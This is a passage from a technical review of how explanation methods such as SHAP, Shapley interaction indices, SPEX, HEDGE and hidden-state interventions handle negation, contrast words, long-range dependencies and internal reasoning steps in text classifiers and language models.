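Leemann and colleagues conclude that their theorem casts doubt on SHAP and similar methods for transformers. The theorem casts doubt only on adding up the scores to predict the output. Some researchers read SHAP scores this way and expect the output to fall by a word's score when they remove the word. When they remove "good" from "not good", the output moves in the opposite direction from the one they expect.

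Shapley values themselves don't require an additive classifier, so the theorem leaves their definition and properties intact.

The theorem also concerns a single set of word weights that must work for every text. SHAP computes new scores for each text, and they only have to describe masked versions of that text. If SHAP replaces each hidden word with one mask token, the text's length stays the same, and the argument from repeated words no longer applies. A transformer that spreads its attention evenly over $n$ positions gives each word 1/$n$ of the weight whatever the other words are, so it could be exactly additive over these masked texts. How far a given classifier is from additive on a given text is an empirical question.

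In another of their experiments, SHAP could easily be blamed for the model's error. Every "perfect" in the made-up data adds 1.5 to the log odds, but SHAP scores for BERT were too high for short runs of "perfect" and too low for long ones. BERT's output was nearly the same for any number of repeats, and identical words have to share it about equally, so each word's score must fall as repeats are added. The SHAP scores described BERT correctly, but BERT had not learned the rule in the data. This distinction matters to scientists who explain a model to learn about its data, which is the use Leemann and colleagues have in mind.

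### Scoring groups of words

A more direct way to recover context is to score the interactions themselves. The Shapley interaction index does for a pair of tokens what the Shapley value does for one:

$$I_{ij}=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the effect of revealing both tokens minus the effects of revealing each one separately, and the index averages it over all sets of other visible tokens. "Not good" has no other tokens, so the index is −1.5 + 0.5 − 2 + 0 = −3 for the reversing classifier and −1.5 + 2 − 0.5 + 0 = 0 for the additive classifier. The index therefore distinguishes two cases that SHAP scores cannot.

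Larger groups of words can also interact, and several indices measure these interactions. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) gives a general formula for a family of them. Suppose that three words add 3 to the class score, but only when all three are visible. Under the Shapley interaction index, this effect contributes 3 to the group of three, 1.5 to each pair within it and 1 to each word. The Banzhaf index, which weights all masked texts equally, gives 3, 1.5 and 0.75. Each index counts the same effect more than once, so it makes no sense to add up its scores. Other indices, such as Faith-Shap, limit the group size and use the scores that best fit the classifier's outputs. An interaction score therefore depends on a convention, just as a SHAP score does.

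A negative interaction can also mean different things. If the four-layer BERT's score for an empty text is 0, the interaction in "perfect perfect" is 2.5 − 2.5 − 2.5 = −2.5, almost as negative as in "not good". But the second "perfect" is redundant, while "not" reverses "good". Only the scores for the separate words show this difference.

The main obstacle is the number of groups. A text of 23 tokens has 253 pairs, but one of 1,000 words has about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) report in *SPEX* that methods that score every group up to a given size become impractical at around 20 inputs.

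### Finding the few groups that matter

SPEX avoids this search by assuming that only a few interactions are large. In one of Kang and colleagues' examples, the input to a classifier is "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods with one score per word give "never" and "fails" positive scores, although neither word is positive by itself, while SPEX assigns the effect to the pair.

It starts by rewriting the classifier's outputs as a sum of terms, one for each group of words. A term switches between plus and minus each time one more word of its group is hidden. Any set of outputs has exactly one such description, called its Fourier transform, and for language models most of the terms are close to zero. SPEX finds the large ones in three steps:

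1. It runs the classifier on 256 masked versions of the text, which follow a random pattern. The pattern lets it sort the terms into 256 sums. Because few terms are large, most sums contain at most one large term.
2. It repeats the runs with certain words switched from visible to hidden or the reverse. A large term changes sign only if the switched words include an odd number of words from its group, so the sequence of sign changes identifies the group. An error-correcting code, like those that protect data sent over a noisy line, determines which words to switch, so that a few wrong signs do no harm.
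3. It subtracts the terms it has found, which can expose others, and continues until it finds no more.

SPEX uses three such patterns. At these settings it needs 21,504 runs for a text of 12 to 36 words and 43,008 for one of 974 to 1,992 words, so the number of runs rises slowly with text length.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on 160 film reviews with a DistilBERT model fine-tuned for sentiment. For each review, they hid random words in 10,000 new ways and checked how well each explanation predicted the class score. They report R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

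| Words in review | LIME (one score per word) | SHAP (one score per word) | Faith-Banzhaf (words and pairs) | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 32–63 | 0.67 | −0.25 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 128–255 | 0.63 | −3.94 | too costly | 0.82 |
| 1,024–2,047 | 0.59 | −17.31 | too costly | 0.71 |

The perfect score for the shortest reviews means little because a text of 14 words has only 16,384 masked versions, fewer than the number of runs SPEX is allowed. The longer reviews do test the method, and SPEX does substantially better than LIME on them. Most of this gain seems to come from including word pairs, which raises R² from 0.67 to 0.90 for reviews of 32 to 63 words. For reviews of 128 to 255 words, SPEX kept 114 terms on average, fewer than there were words, and still predicted the outputs much better than a full list of word scores.

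SHAP's negative results are less alarming than they look because, as Kang and colleagues point out, Shapley values are meant to sum to the output for the full text, not to predict outputs for masked ones. For example, adding the SHAP scores for "Not good" to the true score of the empty text, 0, predicts the four class scores with an R² of 0.31. Starting from 0.75 instead raises R² to 0.65 with the same word scores. Sampling noise may make SHAP's results worse in long texts. LIME's results are therefore a better guide to what one score per word can achieve.

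SPEX also works on models whose weights are secret. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI chat model, a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is moving away from the five people and pulling the lever may cause physical strain. The model wrongly rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley", which suggests that the familiar version of the puzzle had misled the model.

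Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta, was right only 11.8% of the time. SHAP gave positive scores to words around "pulling" and "lever", while SPEX gave many words in the final sentence negative effects. Deleting that sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%, which is consistent with the SPEX result. Although this is only one example, the deletion tests the explanation against the model's behaviour.

### Fewer runs

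Tens of thousands of runs are practical for a small classifier but take a lot of compute for a large model. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut the number by about a factor of ten. They noticed that large interactions are usually hierarchical, meaning that if a group of three words has a large term, the pairs within it tend to have large terms too. To measure this, they took the groups with the largest terms and removed one word at a time from each. On average, more than 80% of the resulting smaller groups also had terms among the largest, for both film reviews and image captions.

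Part of this pattern comes from the arithmetic of the Fourier transform. An effect that requires three words together produces equally large terms for all three words together, each pair and each single word. The hierarchy may therefore be weaker evidence of how language models work than it seems, but it is just as useful for the search.

ProxySPEX runs the classifier on random masked versions of a text and fits gradient-boosted trees to the outputs. Gradient-boosted trees are a series of small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones. A tree might first split on whether "never" is visible and then on whether "fails" is, so it learns an interaction together with its parts. ProxySPEX then calculates the Fourier terms of the trees, without running the classifier again, and keeps the largest. About 200 terms are enough to match the accuracy of the full set.

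Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with LASSO, a method that fits one score per input and sets the least useful scores to zero. For film reviews of 256 to 512 words, they allowed between about 4,000 and 37,000 runs, depending on length. LASSO's accuracy levelled off as the number of runs grew, while ProxySPEX kept improving. More runs can't improve an additive model once its remaining error comes from interactions between inputs.

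ProxySPEX does badly in simulations where large groups have an effect but their parts have none. This is probably a minor problem for text, because such an effect would have to reverse each time another word in the group was hidden.

Thies and colleagues' ProxySHAP also fits trees to the classifier's outputs but estimates Shapley interactions more accurately. It computes them directly from the trees, which is up to 10,000 times faster for deep trees than going through Fourier terms. It can then correct for the trees' errors. Because the index is linear, the classifier's interactions equal the trees' interactions plus those of the difference between the classifier and the trees. ProxySHAP estimates the second part from the classifier runs it already has.

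The correction is noisy, and the noise grows quickly with group size. Thies and colleagues recommend it for fewer than 30 inputs, or when the number of runs is far larger than $n^{k-1}$ for groups of up to $k$ words in a text of $n$ words. For groups of up to three words in a 100-word text, that means far more than 10,000 runs.

ProxySHAP was tested on 54 datasets, mostly tables of numbers but also film reviews classified by a fine-tuned DistilBERT. Its estimates were closer to the exact interactions than those of ProxySPEX and of KernelSHAP-IQ, an extension of Kernel SHAP, often by orders of magnitude. ProxySHAP is based on trees, and so were many of the models for tables, which could favour it, but it kept its advantage on other kinds of model. The test measures how accurately ProxySHAP estimates the Shapley interactions, not how well those interactions predict the classifier's output.

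### How much context can output-only methods recover?

SPEX, ProxySPEX and ProxySHAP use the same information as SHAP, the classifier's outputs for masked texts. For film reviews of 32 to 63 words, SPEX's error is about one fifth of LIME's. Much of the context that SHAP scores leave out is therefore lost because each token gets only one number, and researchers can recover that part without looking inside the model.

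For the longest reviews, SPEX removes less than a third of the error. The rest may come from many small interactions that SPEX doesn't find with its limited number of runs. The outputs for all masked versions of a text determine every interaction between its words, so the remaining error isn't evidence that the missing information exists only in the layers.

These methods inherit SHAP's problem with masking. The random test texts have about half their words hidden, so a high R² shows that an explanation describes the classifier well on badly damaged texts. A list of 200 interactions is also hard to read, which both Kang et al. and Butler et al. name as a limitation.

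Answering a narrower question, such as whether "not" reverses "good" in a particular review, takes only four runs of the classifier: on the full review, without "not", without "good" and without either word. The rest of the text is left unchanged, so the inputs are much closer to the classifier's training data.

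## What happens to words like "but" and to dependencies across long texts?

Thogesan and colleagues list transitions such as "but" among the things that SHAP scores miss. A three-word example shows how far this is true. Suppose a classifier scores the text "charming, but empty". "Charming" alone adds 2 to the class score, "empty" alone adds −2, and "but" alone adds nothing. Any two of the words score the sum of their separate effects, so "charming" and "empty" without "but" score 0. With all three words visible, the criticism outweighs the praise and the score is −1.5.

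The three words therefore have a joint effect of −1.5, which Shapley values split equally, just as with "not good".

| Word | Effect alone | Share of the joint effect | SHAP score | Effect when added last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "charming" | +2 | −0.5 | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| "but" | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| "empty" | −2 | −0.5 | −2.5 | −3.5 |

The word "but" has no sentiment of its own, yet its SHAP score is mildly negative because adding it to the other two words takes the text from neutral to clearly negative. If the same classifier treated the contrast in "empty, but charming" the same way, the joint effect would be +1.5 and "but" would get +0.5. *The Inner Sentiments of a Thought* (2023), which tracks predicted sentiment word by word through a sentence, likewise reports that the prediction at "but" rises or falls depending on what came before. Averaging the SHAP scores of "but" over many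 reviews could therefore give a number near zero, even though the word matters in most of them.

### Do classifiers react to "but"?

A low score for "but" is a fault only if the classifier uses the word. *Revisiting the Importance of Encoding Logic Rules in Sentiment Classification* (Krishna, Jyothi and Iyyer, 2018) studied how classifiers handled such words before BERT existed. In the SST-2 test set, 11.5% of the sentences have the form "A but B" and 17.2% contain a negation. A network with one fixed vector per word labelled 86.0% of all test sentences correctly, but only 78.7% of those with "but". With vectors that depend on the surrounding words, the figures rose to 88.9% and 86.5%.

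Krishna and colleagues also tried forcing the prediction to agree with clause B. This rule added 4.7 percentage points on "but" sentences for the older network but only 0.7 for the one with contextual vectors, which had apparently learned most of the rule from examples. Transformers also seem to gain little from special handling of contrast. *SentiBERT* (2020) presents a version of BERT designed to combine the sentiments of phrases, which beat other BERT variants on contrasting sentences by about 1%.

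Many test sentences with a contrast or a negation are not clearly positive or negative. Nine people rated each of 447 such sentences from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and the average rating fell between 0.1 and 0.9 for 234 of them. A classifier that is uncertain about such a sentence may well give "but" little weight.

Schnake, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Symbolic XAI*, studied how a fine-tuned BERT handles sentences of the form "A but B". Their method describes a prediction with a logical formula about which words are present or absent. It breaks the class score into joint effects of word groups, using either masked texts or the layer-based method LRP, then searches for the formula that correlates best with these effects. For "Strange it is, but delightfully so", the best formula was that "delightfully" is present and "strange it is" is absent. Across 36 sentences,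 83.9% of the best formulas included words from B and 93.5% excluded words from A.

This suggested that BERT mostly ignores clause A, so Schnake and colleagues deleted it. On 410 contrasting sentences, accuracy was 84.63% with the full text and 84.39% with B alone, a difference of one sentence. The test is less demanding than it looks, because they define contrasting sentences as ones where B has the same sentiment as the whole. B alone would therefore be a good guide to the sentiment even if BERT used A.

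If BERT does discard clause A, SHAP scores can be misleading. Suppose the invented classifier ignores "charming" whenever "but" and "empty" are both visible, so that the full text scores −2. Deleting "charming" from the full text then doesn't change the score. SHAP still gives it +1.33, with −0.67 for "but" and −2.67 for "empty", because "charming" raises the score in masked texts where "but" or "empty" is missing. Someone reading the scores would think the classifier had weighed praise against criticism.

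### Scores for phrases

Contextual decomposition was an early attempt to show how phrases combine. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, developed it for LSTMs, recurrent networks that read one word at a time. It uses the network's hidden states, so it isn't output-only. To score a phrase such as "my favorite", it works as follows:

1. It splits every hidden state into two parts, $h=\beta+\gamma$. The part $\beta$ comes from the phrase alone, and $\gamma$ contains everything that involves other words.
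2. Where the network multiplies two quantities, it expands the product. Terms that come only from the phrase go into $\beta$, and terms that mix the phrase with other words go into $\gamma$.
3. Where the network applies a curved function to a sum, it divides the result by averaging over all orders of adding the terms. This is a Shapley value with two to four players.
4. It applies the output layer to the final $\beta$, which gives the phrase's score.

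In the phrase "used to be my favorite", contextual decomposition scored "my favorite" strongly positive and "used to be" strongly negative. Four other methods rated "favorite" negative or neutral. Murdoch and colleagues then collected film reviews in which a long phrase had the opposite sentiment to the whole, such as praise for an actress before a complaint that starts with "but". They measured how well each method separated positive phrases from negative ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Contextual decomposition reached 0.74, compared with 0.61 for a simple gradient method and 0.58 for leave-one-out, which hides one word at a time. They did not test SHAP.

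The test favours methods that score a phrase as if it stood alone. Leave-one-out measures the phrase's effect within its sentence, so the two kinds of score can differ and both be correct. For example, "favorite" may lower the output in its sentence, as "good" does in "not good".

Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, proved that contextual decomposition doesn't fully isolate a phrase, because the value of $\beta$ still depends on the surrounding words. They proposed two alternatives. One corrects the decomposition inside the network, while the other, Sampling and Occlusion, uses only the network's output. It replaces the ten words around the phrase with words from a language model, then records how the output changes when the phrase is hidden. The phrase's score is the average change over 20 such replacements.

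They compared phrase scores for a fine-tuned BERT with people's sentiment ratings of the same phrases in SST-2.

| Method | What it needs | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling and Occlusion | outputs | 0.66 |
| Corrected contextual decomposition | hidden states | 0.60 |
| GradSHAP | gradients | 0.60 |
| Hiding the phrase once | outputs | 0.41 |
| Original contextual decomposition | hidden states | 0.31 |

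GradSHAP combines SHAP with gradients, so its result is weak evidence of how SHAP performs with masked text. The raters also saw each phrase without its sentence, which favors a method that averages over different surroundings, and agreement with human ratings does not show that a method is faithful to the model. Even so, the best method in the table uses only the model's outputs. Jin and colleagues, like Thogesan and colleagues, object that additive scores miss negation and transitions, but Jin and colleagues attribute the problem to adding the scores.

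*Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (2020), by Chen, Zheng and Ji, also uses only the classifier's outputs. Its method, HEDGE, starts with the whole text and repeatedly splits it where the Shapley interaction between neighbouring spans is weakest. This produces a tree of spans, each scored by the classifier's output when only that span is visible. For the negative review "a waste of good performance", LIME picks out "waste", while HEDGE's most important unit is "waste of good". In another review, HEDGE kept "not a bad" together for BERT, which labelled the review correctly. For an LSTM that labelled it incorrectly, HEDGE found no such unit and gave "bad" a separate negative score.

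Nine people then tried to guess an LSTM's predictions from the top-scoring word or phrase. They guessed correctly for 89% of reviews using HEDGE scores, 78% using Shapley values from sampled orders and 56% using Kernel SHAP. HEDGE could show up to five words at a time, which probably made guessing easier.

Recent work on contrast and negation mostly provides examples rather than measurements. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) compared sentiment explanations by eye. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients between a reference input and the text, consistently highlighted negations and intensifiers, while SHAP often looked noisy from token to token. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), a new method selected the whole phrase "very little positive" in a negative review, while other methods tended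 to select "positive" or a nearby word. The display showed only the top 10% of tokens, so a method that ranked "little" just below that cutoff would seem to have missed it.

*An Explainable System for Offensive Content Detection in Nastaliq Urdu* (2026) applied SHAP to four comments. The classifier handled a negated comment correctly, but in three of the four, SHAP gave much of the credit to function words and words about the topic. The researchers note that this may come from SHAP and not from the classifier, and that finding out which would require hiding the words and checking the effect.

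### Words that are far apart

Attention links distant words directly, but transformers don't necessarily make much use of those links. *Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues, 2024) measured interactions between pairs of words while BERT and GPT-2 predicted a missing or next word in Wikipedia text. The interactions weakened steadily with the distance between the two words, and also with the pair's distance from the predicted word. At a given distance, pairs with a close grammatical link interacted more strongly, especially in BERT and especially when the words were far apart.

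A low interaction score for a distant pair is therefore often correct. HEDGE reduces the number of model runs by considering only neighbouring spans, which is reasonable on average but risky where distant words are grammatically linked. The texts in this study had at most 50 tokens, so its results don't cover dependencies across pages.

Subject–verb agreement provides a cleaner test because the correct link is known. In "The boys at the car greet", the verb has to match "boys", not "car". Kersten, Jumelet and colleagues (2021), in *Attention vs non-attention for a Shapley-based explanation method*, applied contextual decomposition to English and Dutch language models, one an LSTM and the other a recurrent network with a single attention head. They expected the subject to get a higher score for the correct verb form ("greet") than for the wrong one ("greets").

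The English attention model chose the right verb for plural subjects in 66% to 99% of cases, depending on the sentence type, but the subject's scores went in the expected direction in only 2% to 16% of cases, compared with 89% to 100% for singular subjects. The LSTM's scores for plural subjects were better but varied widely, from 13% to 91%.

Distance can't be the main cause of these poor scores, because the attention model's scores were almost as bad when the verb came directly after the subject. In those sentences, the model got 99.3% of the verbs right, but only 11.7% of the scores were as expected. The model may treat singular verbs as the default, although Kersten and colleagues found no such bias in its accuracy. The problem may also lie in their extension of contextual decomposition to attention, which computes the subject's share of the attention weights as if the other words contributed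 nothing. Either way, the method that produced these scores uses hidden states, so access to a model's internals doesn't guarantee a sensible account of even a short dependency. Kersten and colleagues left the comparison with SHAP to later work.

Cífka and Liutkus (2022), in *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing*, offer an output-only method for longer texts. It applies to models that predict the next word from the words before it. The model first sees only the last token before the word it has to predict, then the last two, and so on up to 1,023. Let $p(w)$ be the probability of word $w$ with the full context and $p_c(w)$ its probability with only the last $c$ tokens. The information lost by the shorter context, and the score of the token $c$ places back, are

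$$D_c=\sum_w p(w)\log\frac{p(w)}{p_c(w)},\qquad \Delta_c=D_{c-1}-D_c$$

A token scores highly if adding it to the context brings the prediction much closer to the full-context prediction. In a passage that ends with someone being afraid of "birds", the tokens for "owl" and "swoop" a few lines earlier caused large drops in $D_c$.

This is like a Shapley calculation that adds tokens in a single order, from the nearest to the farthest. It needs far fewer runs, and it avoids strange masked texts because these models were trained on passages that could start anywhere.

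Cífka and Liutkus tested two sizes of GPT-2 and the larger GPT-J on eight documents. Most of the improvement in prediction came from contexts of 8 to 256 tokens, and the average score fell steadily with distance. Names were an exception, as they were harder for GPT-J to predict than common nouns when the context was short, but easier from 162 tokens onwards, and predictions of names kept improving after that. A distant mention of a name can therefore help prediction, but if the name also occurs closer to the predicted word, the nearer mention comes first in the order and gets most of the credit.

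### Three reasons for small scores

The exact Shapley formula doesn't use word positions, so the distance between words can't by itself lower a score, though long texts cause other problems.

SHAP splits a joint effect equally among the tokens that produce it. In "charming, but empty", each word gets a third. Real clauses are longer, so each token's share is smaller. If a contrast worth −1.5 depends on 20 tokens together, "but" gets only −0.075, although deleting it would still raise the output by 1.5.

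Words that matter only in combination are the hardest to measure with a limited number of samples. The error of a random sample depends on how much the results vary, so the roughly $10^{60}$ subsets of a 200-token review are less of a problem than they seem. In the contrast that needs 20 tokens, "but" changes the output only in orders where it comes after the other 19, which is one order in 20. With 100 random orders, the typical error is therefore 44% of the score. Reducing it to 10% takes about 1,900 orders, or some 380,000 runs at one run per token in each order.

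Chen and colleagues' results may be an example of this problem. They deleted the top-scoring fifth of the words and measured how far BERT's probability for its original prediction fell. On short reviews, it fell by 0.46 with Shapley values from sampled orders and by 0.41 with Kernel SHAP. On longer reviews, the drops were 0.36 and 0.22. Both methods estimate Shapley values, so the wider gap on longer reviews may reflect poorer estimates from Kernel SHAP. The evidence is indirect, because leave-one-out also reached 0.46 on the short reviews without estimating Shapley values.

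Adding more samples eventually helps very little. *TokenShapley* (2025) tested ContextCite, which hides random parts of a source text to find those that support a model's answer. Its accuracy, measured by F1 score, rose from 0.329 with 8 samples to 0.405 with 64, but only to 0.412 with 256.

Suppose a review calls a film "dull" and later "tedious", and the classifier outputs −3 if either word or both are present and 0 otherwise. Hiding one word doesn't change the output, so leave-one-out gives both words zero. SHAP averages over the orders in which the words can be added, and whichever is added first gets the whole −3, so each word scores −1.5. With ten such words, each scores −0.3. A remark about the ticket price that lowers the output by 0.4 would then rank above each of them, although together they lower it by more than seven times as much. Such redundancy is probably common in long reviews,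 which tend to repeat their verdict.

Each problem needs a different repair.

| Problem | Larger units | More samples | Interaction terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit split over many tokens | Yes. With A, "but" and B as units, "but" gets a third again | No. The exact score is just as small | Yes, but long clauses need terms for many words |
| Too few samples | Yes. Twelve sentences have only 4,096 subsets | Yes, up to a point | No. There are more numbers to estimate |
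| Redundant evidence | Only if one unit holds all the mentions | No. The exact score is just as small | For two mentions, yes (+3). For ten, each of the 45 pairs gets only +0.33 |

Redundancy is also a problem for SPEX and similar methods. They hide about half the words at random, so they hide all ten mentions together in roughly one masked text in a thousand.

Larger units help with two of the problems and sometimes with the third, but most methods build them from neighbouring words. *PE* (2024) warns that such units can lose long-range dependencies, and they can't combine mentions from different paragraphs. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules* (2022) allows units made of words that aren't adjacent. Deleting the words its method ranked highest lowered the classifier's probability by an average of 62.8 points across two datasets, compared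 with 56.2 for LIME and 54.7 for HEDGE. Someone who already suspects that a review repeats itself can hide all the mentions at once. In the example with ten negative words, one extra run would show the full effect of −3.

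## What can no method learn from inputs and outputs alone?

Larger units, more samples and interaction terms each repair some weakness of SHAP scores, and all of them work from the classifier's outputs. None of them can show where in the network a prediction took shape, however many runs a researcher can afford. The argument is short:

1. Apart from the list of tokens, the Shapley formula contains only the subset scores $v(S)$.
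2. Each $v(S)$ is the classifier's output for one masked version of the text.
3. Two networks with the same outputs for all masked versions therefore have the same SHAP scores.
4. Interaction scores of any order use the same $v(S)$, so they are also the same for both networks.
5. More samples only bring an estimate closer to the exact score, and both networks have the same exact score.

Some output-only methods also run the classifier on other texts, as Sampling and Occlusion does when it replaces the words around a phrase. But no choice of texts can distinguish networks that give the same output for every text.

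Such a pair is easy to construct. Suppose three layers are enough to classify short reviews, and the second of them reverses "good" after "not". We can add idle layers, whose attention and feed-forward blocks both add zero and so leave every hidden state unchanged. BERT also rescales after each addition, so its idle layers would need settings that leave an already rescaled vector unchanged. The network resolves the negation in layer 2 if nine idle layers follow the three working ones, and in layer 11 if the idle layers come first. Both networks give the same output for every text. If those outputs match the earlier "not good" example, SHAP gives "not" −2.0 and "good" +0.5 in both, with an interaction of −3.

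The difference could still matter to a developer who wants a faster classifier, because deleting the last nine layers changes none of the first network's predictions but removes every working layer from the second.

### Why theorists want this property

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, made it a basic requirement for attribution methods and called it implementation invariance: networks with equal outputs for all inputs must get identical attributions. Their example is a pair of tiny networks with two numbers as input, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise:

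$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr),\qquad g=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr)$$

When both inputs are 0, the expression inside the outer brackets is −1 in $f$ and 0 in $g$, but the outer ReLU turns both into 0. The outputs agree for all other inputs too. For $x_1=3$ and $x_2=1$, both networks output 1, and the Shapley values measured from (0, 0) are 1.5 and −0.5 in both. Some layer-based rules, including LRP, can give two such networks different scores.

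Sundararajan and colleagues' axiom of implementation invariance requires networks that compute the same function to receive the same attributions. They argue that attribution means dividing the credit for an output among the inputs, a definition that doesn't mention how the network is built. Many networks have more parameters than they need, so several settings can produce the same function, and the random starting point of training may decide which one a developer gets. It would be odd if that changed the explanation given to someone refused a loan. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) applies the axiom to interactions between inputs and warns that scores which violate it may reflect unimportant aspects of a model's structure. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SHAP among the methods that satisfy it.

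Access to the weights doesn't automatically remove this limit. Integrated gradients needs the weights, but by the chain rule, networks that compute the same function have the same gradient, whatever their intermediate steps. Integrated gradients can distinguish slightly more than SHAP can, because it evaluates the network at vectors between the reference input and the word embeddings. No actual text produces those vectors, so two classifiers that agree on every text could still differ there.

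Whether a network's internal structure matters depends on the question. SHAP scores can be exactly right for someone who asks which words made a review negative, since that person has no reason to care whether layer 2 or layer 11 handled "not". But someone who wants to shorten or repair the network needs to know which layer did, and the scores don't contain that information. Sundararajan and colleagues accept a similar limit for integrated gradients, writing that the method does not address "the logic employed by the network".

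### Sentiment stored at commas

A model's internal computation can be quite different from what one might infer from a list of word scores. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) studied GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of models that predict the next word. They found a "sentiment direction" in the space of hidden states. Positive and negative words lie far apart along this direction, so a hidden state's position along it gives a rough reading of its sentiment.

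These readings can show where a model handles negation. In "You never fail. Don't doubt it.", the words "fail" and "doubt" read as negative in the first layers of the smallest GPT-2 and as positive a few layers later. Over 27 examples, the reading flipped between layers 1 and 10 in 78% to 100% of cases, depending on how the researchers calculated the direction. Output-only scores can't show this change between layers. The readings alone don't prove that later layers use the flipped value, so Tigges and colleagues also changed the hidden states and observed the output.

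This test used a 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia and film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the source of SST-2. It included only reviews that contained a comma and that the model labelled correctly, so accuracy started at 100%.

| Change to the hidden states | Accuracy afterwards | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Remove random directions at all tokens | almost unchanged | under 1% |
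| Remove the sentiment direction at all tokens | 62% | 71% |
| Remove the sentiment direction at commas only | 82% | 18% |
| Replace each comma's state with an average comma state | 81% | 17% |

Tigges and colleagues conclude that nearly half of the sentiment direction's effect passes through commas, because commas account for 18 of the 38 percentage points lost. "Nearly half" is probably generous. The share is only about a quarter (18 out of 71) when measured by the logit difference, though that is still a lot for a punctuation mark with no sentiment of its own.

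They got a larger effect with short stories about two people, one who loves parties and one who hates them, in which the model predicts how one of them feels about an invitation. Swapping in the hidden states of the opposite preference lowered the logit difference by 38% at only the words before the comma, by 37% at only the commas, and by 75% at both. In a version with periods, they added irrelevant text after each preference. The period had 0.29 times the effect of the phrase before it with no added text, and 1.15 times the effect with 22 added tokens.

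SHAP would instead measure the effect of hiding the comma in the input. The model might then collect the sentiment at another position, so the comma could score close to zero. The influence of "hates" that normally passes through the comma would count towards the score for "hates". That is reasonable, since the information enters the network at "hates" and the comma only stores it.

Output-only tests can show that punctuation matters. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) report in *LLM-Microscope* that removing commas, articles and other minor words from the input consistently lowers the performance of language models on a knowledge exam and a long-text test. Such a test doesn't show what the comma's hidden state contains or at which layer it matters.

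*Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) sets hidden states in GPT-2 to zero, one layer at a time. In layer 4 and in the last five layers, keeping only the state at the question mark was enough for high performance, and removing only that state badly hurt performance. The states at periods were necessary in layers 0 to 4, but not sufficient there. A single score per punctuation mark cannot show these differences between layers.

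Fine-tuned classifiers may not use commas this way. In GPT-2 and Pythia, each position receives information only from earlier ones, so the end of a clause is a natural place to summarize the clause. In BERT, every position has access to the whole text, and the CLS token already collects information from it.

### Steps that match no word

A comma can have a SHAP score because it is a token, but some intermediate steps don't appear in the text and so can't have one. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, use the prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". One way to complete it is to identify the singer, Stevie Wonder, whose name isn't in the prompt, and then recall his mother.

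Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for a step of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic. The model correctly completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might first infer that the state is Texas, or it might have memorised a direct link from Dallas to Austin. Changing "Dallas" to "Oakland" and getting "Sacramento" wouldn't show which explanation is right, because the model could have memorised that pair too.

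Their method replaces parts of the network with about 30 million "features", units that often respond to a single recognisable concept, and draws a graph of how the features influence each other. The graph for this prompt contained a group of features for Texas. Without changing the prompt, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated the California features from the Oakland prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento". When they suppressed the Dallas features instead, it named other state capitals. This is good evidence for an internal Texas step, although Lindsey and colleagues find that a shortcut operates alongside it.

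They also found a hidden step at a line break. Before the model wrote a line ending in "rabbit", features for "rabbit" were already active at the end of the previous line, and changing those features affected the final word only when the change was made at that position. But the evidence is selective, because the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they found planned words in about half of the poems.

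*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) reports similar interventions on models that process images and text. In 40 cases, the model saw a national flag and had to answer a question about the country's capital that named neither the country nor the capital. Replacing the part of the internal state related to the country could redirect the final answer, and also replacing the part related to the capital gave more control over the answer. Replacing the whole internal state produced the target answer every time, which makes it a useful control condition but weaker evidence about which concept was responsible.

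To locate a step, researchers can measure the effect of each hidden state separately. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) describes a version with three runs. The first uses the original question, and the second adds random noise to the embedding of its subject. The third uses the original question again, but with the hidden state at position $i$ and layer $l$ taken from the noisy run. With $P$ as the probability of the correct answer, the effect is

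$$IE(i,l)=P_{\text{clean}}-P_{\text{patch}}^{(i,l)}$$

Researchers can also read hidden states for concepts they didn't specify in advance. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, which estimates the words a hidden state makes the model more likely to produce, now or later, on average over many contexts. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" in its middle layers, though neither word was in the prompt or the answer. The lens detects only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network.

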